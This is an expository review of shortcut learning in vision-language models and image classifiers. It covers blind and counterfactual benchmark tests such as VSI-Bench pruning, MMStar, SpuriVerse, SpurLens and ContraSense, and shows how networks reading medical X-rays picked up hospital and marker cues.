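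*ReVSI* tested more directly whether such models fall back on regularities when they have a video. It removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct count was always zero. GPT-5.2 got 74.0% of these questions right and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, but none of six models trained for spatial reasoning got more than 8.1%. Those six clearly did not base their counts on the object. They may have learned that the answer is never zero, which is a regularity of this kind of training data.

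### Pruning VSI-Bench

Developers can use the bias scores to decide which questions to delete or rewrite. Iterative Bias Pruning deletes a batch of the questions with the highest scores, then retrains the text-only model and recalculates the scores for the rest. It stops when it reaches a set number of deletions or when no remaining score is above a threshold. The scores have to be recalculated because deletions change the regularities in the remaining questions. For example, once enough questions with the answer "2" are gone, "3" may become the best guess.

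Deleting any questions can change a model's score, so Brown and colleagues compared each deletion method with deleting the same number of questions at random. They measured the visual gain of the LLaVA-Video-7B model they had trained on similar questions.

| Method | Questions deleted | Visual gain (points) | Visual gain after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Iterative pruning, ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
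| Iterative pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1–14.7 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Brown and colleagues used the hand-written filters to make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version they released. These filters use answer statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. On the remaining questions, the model scored 32.0% without the videos, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with them, down from 57.1%.

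Part of the drop in the blind score follows from the method, because filters that remove questions with typical answers must lower the score of a model that gives typical answers. The comparison with random deletion is better evidence that the choice of questions mattered. The deleted questions still tested vision to some extent, since the published averages imply that the model scored about 56% on them without the videos and 64% with them.

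The visual gain grew substantially for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. For the other five, the change was between −0.5 and +2.2 points. One would expect this if the regularities mainly help models that have learned them. It also means a high bias score for a question doesn't show that a given model used a shortcut to answer it.

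Pruning can also distort a benchmark's mix of difficulty. The filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. Among questions about an object's direction, they removed 85.7% of the medium ones but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the easy share rose from 22% to 55%. Brown and colleagues therefore offer the pruned set as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) nevertheless treats a model's modest fall, from 62.7% on VSI-Bench to 56.4% on the debiased version, as confirmation of robust spatial understanding. That fall reflects both the loss of shortcuts and the change in difficulty, so interpreting it would require blind scores on both versions.

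The deletions may have created new regularities too. If few objects of average size remain, a model could learn to avoid guessing the average size. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the pruned benchmark. They also found no single correct set of questions to delete. When a language model and a simpler statistical model each picked 200, only about 19 were on both lists.

*ReVSI* took the more laborious approach of rebuilding the benchmark. Its developers remeasured the objects by hand, corrected wrong answers, restored questions about single objects and added questions about the combined count of two kinds of object. Gemini 3 Pro's counting score rose from 45.3% on VSI-Bench to 60.1% on the new benchmark, while the score of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, fell from 74.0% to 46.9%, so the old benchmark had ranked the two in the wrong order. The reversal cannot be attributed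 to shortcuts alone, because the answers and the videos' coverage changed along with the balance of questions.

### Filters for MMStar and MMMU-Pro

Other developers have filtered questions using text-only models that they did not train on the benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark built this way. Its developers gave eight text-only models 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, including "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" They deleted every question that at least three of the models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 questions.

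*MMMU-Pro* tested four text-only models on MMMU's questions, and each model tried each question ten times. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the paper removed questions that at least three of the models could answer. It then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts dropped 70 of those. The paper also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, because some options still gave the answer away.

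The second rule, from MMMU-Pro, is much less likely to delete a question because of lucky guesses. If eight models guess at random among four options, at least three of them will be right 32% of the time. Under the second rule, random guessing would delete about one question in 33,000. Even if each model guessed once and gave that same answer all ten times, the rule would delete only 5% of questions.

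Neither filter checks for patterns that a model could learn from the other questions, though the stress test found few in MMStar. Both also depend on which questions language models could answer in 2024. Text-only models scored close to chance on MMStar when it came out, but GPT-5.1 later answered almost half of MMMU-Pro without the pictures. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied a new filter to 18 benchmarks, using five more recent models, and removed 40.7% of the questions as answerable from text. After also removing questions that were too easy or faulty, it kept only 15.7% of MMMU.

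Some of what looks like knowledge may be memory of benchmark questions seen in training. The MMStar paper reports that Sphinx-X-MoE answered 43.6% of MMMU questions correctly without the pictures, compared with 25.7% for the language model it was built on. The paper suggests that benchmark questions had leaked into the training on pictures and text. Training on similar questions, or a greater willingness to guess, could also raise the score. The stress test doesn't separate memorised questions from general knowledge either, since both raise the original model's score.

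Shortcuts may matter less than they seem to when ranking models. Yuan and colleagues deleted 69% of the questions in total, yet the order of 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Shortcuts are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a score to measure vision. Filtering can also leave a high proportion of bad questions. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) found that only 35.6% of the picture-search queries it checked were well formed, even though they had all passed a filter for shortcuts.

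Open-ended questions leave less room for guessing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 all three times, which suggests that most of those passes were lucky.

### Questions that need only the picture

A benchmark can also fail in the opposite way, by letting a model answer from the picture without the question. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced the picture, the question or both with ones from other test items, but kept the original answer options. Three vision-language models with 8 to 34 billion parameters then answered each item, and the table shows the accuracy of their majority vote on three of the benchmarks.

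| Benchmark | Right picture and question | Right question only | Right picture only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench, Chinese version (general) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that only four of the 23 benchmarks, including POPE, require the picture and question together. POPE does this by asking some questions with the answer "yes" and others with the answer "no" about the same picture. Many benchmarks designed to prevent answers from the text alone, including MMStar and MMMU-Pro, turned out to allow answers from the picture alone.

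The label "picture only" is slightly misleading, because the answer options often reveal the question. In one example, the model received a picture of two creatures, the irrelevant question "Where is the giraffe located in the picture?" and the options competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. It correctly chose symbiotic. This is poor evidence that the model understood the question it was given, though it suggests that the model got information from the picture. The example is therefore evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't support the claim that the model only recombines words.

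Swapping pictures also measures something different from removing them. On counting questions about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the models scored 4% with the right question and a wrong picture, but 22% when both were wrong. They probably counted the objects in the wrong picture. On questions about relative location, they scored 54% with a wrong picture. Averaged, these results look close to chance. COCO is one of the four benchmarks that supposedly need both inputs.

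### When knowledge makes the picture redundant

Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the picture unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its source, and leave developers to decide whether to accept it. One objection is that people also use knowledge this way, and that doing so is a legitimate part of understanding.

The objection is right about some questions. *MMMU-Pro* describes an MMMU question that asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, an American farmers' organisation that appears as a figure in a cartoon. Llama 3 70B answered "Western farmers" without the cartoon, as a historian could have. No change to the cartoon would make that answer wrong. The model showed some knowledge of history, and the only mistake would be to count its answer as evidence of vision.

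Another MMMU question requires naming the five labelled stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3's reply included a note that it had no picture and gave the stages in their standard order, which was correct. The same reply would have been wrong if the artist had put the labels in a different order. General knowledge can supply a likely answer here, as it can for the height of a particular refrigerator, but only the figure can confirm it. When a different picture could change the correct answer, a model that relies on knowledge alone has not done the task, even if its answer is right.

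Interpreting a picture can also involve prior knowledge. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the scale of a scene, since a small room close up can look the same as a large one further away. People judge the scale from things whose size they know, such as doors and beds. A model that does this is combining the image with its knowledge, and a filter that deletes objects of typical size removes many of the cases in which the method works. Objects of unusual size are the better test, because the model has to give the picture more weight than the average size.

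Models also differ in how readily they answer from knowledge alone. In *ReVSI*, InternVL3.5-38B scored 48.6% on object sizes when the video was black, compared with 0.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. With the real videos, InternVL scored 70.2% and Qwen scored 68.6%. *ReVSI* concludes that InternVL relies much more on what it expects to see. But the black videos show only that InternVL guesses more readily. Both models may know the usual size of a bed and use that knowledge when a video shows one.

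The argument that text-only models are using real knowledge of the world is weakest for regularities such as the frequent answer "2". This pattern reflects how VSI-Bench's questions were chosen, so learning it would not help a model count objects in other buildings.

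## Pictures changed so that the usual cue misleads

A blind test cannot detect a shortcut that uses the picture. Suppose half the photographs in a benchmark show rain, and an umbrella appears in 95% of the rainy ones and 5% of the dry ones. A program that answers "rain" whenever it detects an umbrella scores 95%. Without the photographs, it scores 50% by guessing. Its visual gain is therefore 45 points, although it never checks the sky.

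A picture of someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine would expose this program. It is an example of a counterfactual picture, one altered so that the usual cue or expectation points to the wrong answer. In the cleanest version of the test, the experimenter keeps the question and the correct answer the same and changes only the cue:

cue effect = accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the misleading cue

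On sunny scenes, the umbrella program is always right when there is no umbrella and always wrong when there is one, so its cue effect is 100 points. A program that uses the sky instead has a cue effect of zero. A good model's answer should stay the same when an umbrella is added, unlike in a minimal pair, where the change reverses the correct answer.

### Texture against shape

In 2019 Geirhos, lead author of the paper on shortcut learning, published an early test of this kind with other colleagues. One picture had the outline of a cat and the cracked grey skin of an elephant, and another had the outline of an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, while four image classifiers tended to name the texture.

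These cue-conflict pictures show which cue prevails, but a low shape score can also mean that a network recognised neither object. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, when the only shape cue was the outline, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in more than a third. Texture made up 44% of the shape and texture answers (27/(27 + 35)), so the networks slightly favoured shape. People named the shape in 87% of trials, though only they were told to. The paper points out that 87% exceeds the networks' shape and texture answers combined. This is good evidence that people recognise outlines better, but it doesn't show that texture misled the networks.

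A September 2026 study in *iScience* isolated the cues instead of setting them against each other. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some were black silhouettes and others were patches of texture without an outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the overall outline. When only the silhouette could identify an object, every network did worse than people.

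The evidence shows that this gap is widespread but does not establish that it is permanent. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls it structural and not fixable. But the main explanation Voss reports is that networks learn to depend on texture during training because texture and label go together so reliably in large picture collections. The article also lists possible remedies, including synthetic training pictures, but notes that the study did not measure how much they would narrow the gap.

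Researchers also disagree about what the ideal result would be. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks that process a picture in a single forward pass will stay biased towards texture until developers change their architecture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) objects to making networks choose between shape and texture, since a robust vision system should combine them. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label until the experimenter decides that shape determines it. Questions about ordinary scenes avoid this difficulty, because the weather in a sunny scene is still sunny when someone is holding an umbrella.

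### How SpuriVerse isolates a misleading cue

Vision-language models learn from such large collections of data that nobody can list the spurious correlations in advance. One way round this is to ask a model which features matter. MM-SpuBench, a 2024 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, asks which feature best identifies an object in a picture and offers one essential feature and three spurious ones. But a model might recognise the object by the essential feature and still name a spurious one, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, point out. They started from a model's actual mistakes and worked back to the cues:

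1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o examined these errors and proposed spurious cues for 1,717 of them. Members of the research team reviewed the proposals and accepted 194.
3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene for each accepted question. The correct answer was the same in both, but only one scene contained the misleading cue.
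4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. Yang and colleagues kept a question if the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

This left 124 correlations. Each has its original photograph and ten synthetic pictures with the misleading cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. In one picture, a person is walking with ski poles, and models label the person as skiing.

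The last step, comparing pictures with and without the cue, matters most because it is an experiment. The second step relies on GPT-4o to diagnose its own errors, using a prompt that said each error was most likely due to a spurious correlation. But ten pictures per group is a small sample. If the cue made no difference and each of the three models was right half the time, at least one would still show a 30-point drop for about 35% of the questions. Of the 194 questions, 64% passed, which chance alone can't explain, but some of the 124 correlations may not be real.

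The 124 are only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The procedure would miss any cue that GPT-4o or the reviewers did not think of, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often shortcuts cause mistakes.

### Scores on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original photographs, the synthetic pictures with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

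| Model | Original photographs | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
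| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Every model scored below chance on the original photographs. GPT-4o scored low by design, because the set contains only questions it had already got wrong. Its 47.2% on the new pictures is a fairer measure, and only o3 and o4-mini did better. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max were also used to select the questions in the last step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Llama and LLaVA models were not used in the selection, so their below-chance scores suggest that many models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

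The difference between the last two columns, 33 to 52 points, overstates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions are about other things and may be easier. The synthetic pictures without the cue would make a better comparison, but Yang and colleagues used them to select the questions and left them out of their main results.

They also use "spurious correlation" broadly. In 37% of the cases, the model answered about the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the subject of the question, for example a jumping figure in the centre instead of someone sitting in the corner. Other cases include mistaking a mannequin for a real person, a recognition error that need not involve any regularity in the training data.

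GPT-4o scored higher when the prompt warned it that some features might be misleading and asked it to describe them before answering. Its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original photographs and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the synthetic pictures, and fell by only two points on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues consider this a moderate improvement, since the result on the original photographs is about what guessing would achieve. The gain still suggests that poor visual perception does not explain all the errors, because the pictures were the same. However, a warned model could also do better by rejecting whichever option the cue suggests, without working out what the picture shows.

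### Training on some correlations and testing on others

Yang and colleagues then trained two small open models on part of SpuriVerse and tested them on correlations they had held back. Learning only that ski poles do not imply skiing would not help a model with umbrellas. The results below are averages over five random splits, each with about 25 held-back correlations.

| Training data | Held-back photographs: Llama 3.2 11B / Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions: Llama 3.2 11B / Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
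|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Original photographs with misleading cues | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Synthetic pictures with misleading cues | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Training on synthetic pictures roughly doubled both models' accuracy on real photographs with unfamiliar cues. Yang and colleagues infer that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. They take the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that the models had been using shortcuts to answer them.

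Another explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer. That answer was always wrong in both the training and test pictures, so a model following this rule would score well without understanding the scene any better. It would also score worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training should discourage the rule, and models trained this way kept most but not all of their improvement. Separating the two explanations would require pictures in which the same cue is sometimes right, such as people with umbrellas in both sunshine and rain.

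### Missed objects and invented objects

*Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in real photographs, which avoids the oddities of synthetic ones. For any object and cue, a photograph can contain both, only the object, only the cue, or neither. A model that uses roads as a cue for fire hydrants should miss some hydrants away from roads and report hydrants on some roads that have none.

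In a procedure called SpurLens, researchers first asked GPT-4 for things that often appear in pictures of an object without being part of it. For each of these cues, an object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly they showed it. The researchers took the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asked the model being tested, in three different wordings, whether the object was in the picture. They checked by hand that the cue was present at one end and absent at the other.

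The table shows how often four models answered "yes" for photographs from COCO, averaged over the kinds of object.

| Model | Object present: with the cue / without it | Object absent: with the cue / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.5% / 81.5% | 11.7% / 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 94.8% / 82.0% | 16.1% / 3.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.3% / 81.5% | 20.4% / 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% / 69.7% | 9.8% / 1.1% |

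The models missed two to four times as many objects when the usual surroundings were absent. They also reported objects that weren't there five to nine times as often in the usual surroundings. On photographs from ImageNet, another large collection, that increase was at least thirteenfold, but from a very low starting point. GPT-4o-mini's rate, for example, rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap for each object, and picking the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the gap. Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by applying the same selection to random rankings, which gave smaller gaps. But they could not rule out every other difference between the photographs. A toaster outside a kitchen may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would make it harder to recognise. Tests for invented objects avoid this problem but depend on accurate labels,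 because a "yes" is only wrong if the object is really absent. The researchers excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the COCO results because the labels often missed them.

To hold the scene constant, they deleted the patches that contained the object before the image encoder processed them. The three open models still reported the object in 34–39% of COCO photographs with the cue and 15–17% of those without it. Some of these reports may have occurred because the deleted area has roughly the object's outline and the models had seldom processed such incomplete pictures. Both factors would apply with or without the cue, so they don't explain the difference between the rates.

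When the picture was completely black, the models said "yes" at most 7% of the time, so the wording of the question contributed little to the false reports. They came mainly from the rest of the scene, and a blind test would have missed almost all of them.

Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that the image encoder is largely responsible for the problem. They trained simple classifiers to detect objects from an encoder's output, with no language model involved. These classifiers recognised about 6% fewer objects when the usual surroundings were missing, a drop similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same photographs. The result shows that the encoder's output contains the cue, but the classifiers may have learned to use it from their training photographs, where objects also tended to appear in their usual surroundings.

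Changes to the prompt mostly shifted the balance between the two kinds of error. When LLaVA was asked to describe the picture first, its rate of invented objects fell from 12.5% to 5.6% with the cue present, but the share of objects it recognised without their cue also fell, from 85% to 72%. An instruction to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds made it say "yes" more often in every condition, which nearly doubled the rate of invented objects to 24.6%. A similar warning had helped on SpuriVerse, where the questions were multiple choice and the tempting answer was always wrong.

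### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

A cue can also be common knowledge about an object. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, a 2025 paper by Vo and colleagues, alters parts of familiar animals and logos in pictures and tests models on counting those parts. Counting is useful because a wrong answer can reveal its cause. If a dog in a picture has five legs, a model that answers "four" may be relying on its knowledge of dogs, but one that answers "six" has probably miscounted. If poor vision were the only problem, wrong answers should be both above and below the correct number, and a model should do no better at counting five similar shapes on an unfamiliar object.

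*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of expectations. Its benchmark, ContraSense, includes pictures of a black banana, a cat towering over a city and an ice cube on fire. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and an image generator made pictures from the descriptions. Five people then removed or corrected items in which the picture did not match its description or the question gave away the answer, as in "What color is the green tiger in the image?" They also excluded pictures in which the relevant detail was small. Of about 18,000 candidates, 4,698 questions remained.

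Each picture comes with six questions, which cover the kind of object, its colour, the number of objects, the relation between two objects, whether an object is unusual, and the picture's strangest feature. For comparison, Lin and colleagues made a similar set with ordinary scenes.

| Model | ContraSense | Ordinary scenes | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 86.1% | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0% | 92.0% | 37.9 |
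| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 85.4% | 33.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.0% | 85.4% | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.1% | 80.7% | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.6% | 81.7% | 44.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 36.9% | 79.2% | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 35.9% | 81.0% | 45.1 |
| People | 96.0% | – | – |

These percentages look worse than they are because a picture counts as correct only if the model answers all six questions correctly. In symbols, the score is

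(1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to question j about picture i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of pictures. The 4,698 questions make 783 groups of six, and GPT-4.1's score corresponds to 470 of them. If its errors on the six questions were independent, it would have answered about 92% of individual questions correctly, compared with about 99% for people. That is still a clear gap, but GPT-4.1 evidently got most of its answers from the pictures or by sensible inference.

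The comparison with ordinary scenes has a more serious flaw, because models can almost always answer one of the ordinary-scene questions without the picture. Ordinary scenes contain nothing strange, so Lin and colleagues replaced the question about the strangest feature with one about common sense. When they gave the models random noise instead of the pictures, the models still got more than 95% of the common-sense questions right on average.

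This could account for a large part of the drop. Suppose a model answers each of the other five questions correctly 97% of the time in both sets. If it always gets the sixth question right for ordinary pictures, it answers all six correctly for 0.97⁵, or 86%, of them. If it identifies the strangest feature only 70% of the time, its ContraSense score is 0.86 × 0.70, or 60%. These two scores match GPT-4.1's, even though the imaginary model reads objects, colours and numbers equally well in both sets. Separate scores for each question are therefore more useful than the combined score for deciding whether strange scenes distort what a model reports.

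The models did worst on pictures of objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function, such as the burning ice. GPT-4.1 got all six questions right for 45% of these pictures, compared with 59–62% for the other kinds. Lin and colleagues describe most models' performance in this category as nearly random, but random guessing would almost never get all six right. Judging from the percentages, the category has only 110 pictures.

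The models tended to choose options near the top of the list, and Lin and colleagues' scoring program recorded option A whenever it could not find an answer in the response. Some errors therefore had nothing to do with common sense.

ContraSense appeared in November 2026, but the newest model it tested was GPT-4.1, and SpuriVerse and SpurLens also used models from early 2025 or before. The closest test of a newer model is ReVSI's use of videos without the counted object, which GPT-5.2 mostly handled correctly. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores above don't show how current models would do on the same pictures.

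### Weak perception, synthetic pictures and reasonable priors

A model may fail on a counterfactual picture because it can't make out the relevant detail. The human scores on ContraSense show that the pictures are clear enough for people, but not that the model's encoder resolves them. Comparing the same scene with and without the cue is more informative, since a model that correctly reports sunshine when there is no umbrella can evidently recognise sunshine. But adding an umbrella also adds clutter and may hide part of the sky. Adding an irrelevant object of the same size, such as a suitcase, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the clutter. An experimenter can also crop the picture to the relevant detail. If a model counts a dog's legs correctly in a close-up but not when the whole dog is visible, the problem is not resolution.

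Synthetic pictures may also fail to show what was requested, because image generators learn from ordinary pictures too. A request for a black banana might produce a dark yellow one. In SpuriVerse, the same generator made the pictures with and without the cue, so a general difficulty with synthetic images would affect both groups. But strange scenes may still come out less clearly than ordinary ones, which is why both SpuriVerse and ContraSense needed people to check the pictures. SpurLens is the best evidence that flaws in synthetic images don't explain the errors, because it found similar errors in real photographs.

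Relying on a prior can also be the right thing to do when the evidence is weak. Bayes' rule shows how weak it has to be:

odds after seeing the picture = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the visual evidence is if the dog has five legs than if it has four. Suppose one dog in 10,000 has five legs. In a blurred photograph, an apparent fifth leg might have a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds are still about 500 to 1 in favour of four legs, so "four" is the sensible answer. In a sharp photograph, the ratio might be a million, which makes five legs about 100 times more likely than four. Most people would count the legs in the sharp photograph and trust what they know about dogs in the blurred one.

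A wrong answer about a single picture therefore doesn't show that a model weighed the evidence badly. Experimenters could show the same five-legged dog at several levels of blur. A model that uses its prior sensibly should switch from "four" to "five" as the picture becomes clearer, while one that ignores the legs will answer "four" at every level. Experimenters could also change the prior by stating in the prompt that some of the pictures have been edited. The first model should then switch to "five" at a higher level of blur, but still answer "four" for unedited dogs. The test needs unedited dogs because a model that had only learned to contradict expectations would otherwise pass.

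## Medical images: correct answers with faulty reasons

Faulty reasoning does more harm when a model interprets an X-ray than when it interprets a picture of a five-legged dog. A surgeon may act on the findings in a report as well as the diagnosis, and a shortcut that gives the right answer in one hospital may fail in another. Medical researchers encountered such shortcuts years before vision-language models could take scans as input.

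### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained and tested convolutional networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

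A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one does well on this measure. Of the X-rays from these two hospitals, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of those with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 79.9% of those without it. Counting a tie as half a success,

AUC = 0.915 × 0.799 + ½ (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.857

This rule scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test set. To use it, a network must be able to tell where an X-ray came from, and a network they trained to do this was right more than 99.9% of the time.

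The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, because identifying the hospital doesn't help when every X-ray comes from the same one. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. An uneven split raised the AUC on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana.

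The two networks each trained on a single hospital's X-rays had AUCs of only 0.725 and 0.756 at Indiana, so the shortcut seems to have inflated the joint network's score more than it damaged its ability to detect pneumonia. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few for a precise comparison.

COVID-19 detection was a more extreme case. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data collected this way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

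DeGrave and colleagues then altered individual X-rays to find out what the networks were using. Radiographers mark an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of marker differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds.

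Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some cues, such as the patient's sex or position, may predict the diagnosis at both hospitals. Treatment can also leave a cue in the image. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes classifiers that detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain, which doctors insert after diagnosing the collapse. Performance fell when the researchers excluded X-rays with drains, which come from the patients for whom a diagnosis is least useful.

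### Stress tests on journal quizzes

It is harder to test a vision-language model on images from a hospital it hasn't seen, because its training data come from all over the web. In the Microsoft Research study *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead altered the questions and images in existing benchmarks. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, mainly on quiz questions from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

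In the first test, which removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. Clinicians judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text alone, so the small drop there is mostly due to the questions themselves.

The next test used only NEJM questions that Gu and colleagues had selected as impossible to answer without the picture. The reported percentages imply that there were 175 questions. Each has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the pictures. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

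The text of one question is only "What is the diagnosis?", and the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the photograph, three of the five models chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis. They may have memorized the published question, or inferred which disease an editor would choose for a photographic quiz.

Gu and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by changing the options. The table gives accuracy on the 175 questions.

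| Model | Original options: without picture / with | Reordered: without / with | All four wrong options replaced: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% / 66.3% | 32.0% / 70.9% | 20.0% / 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% / 67.4% | 33.1% / 70.3% | 17.1% / 92.6% |
| o3 | 37.7% / 61.7% | 31.4% / 64.0% | 20.0% / 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% / 58.9% | 33.7% / 55.4% | 17.1% / 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% / 46.3% | 0.6% / 46.9% | 2.3% / 84.0% |

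Reordering the answer options tests whether a model relies on an option's position or letter. Three of the four models that usually answered without the pictures did somewhat worse after reordering, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a shortcut based on position. The largest drop was 11 questions out of 175, so some of this could be noise. In their printed examples, the original options are in alphabetical order, which should reveal little about which one is correct. If the drop is real, it more likely comes from having memorized the published questions than from a general rule about positions.

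Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. Accuracy without the pictures fell to chance, even though the question and the correct option stayed the same. The models' advantage over chance must have come from the original set of options, either because the set matched a memorized question or because some options were easy to rule out.

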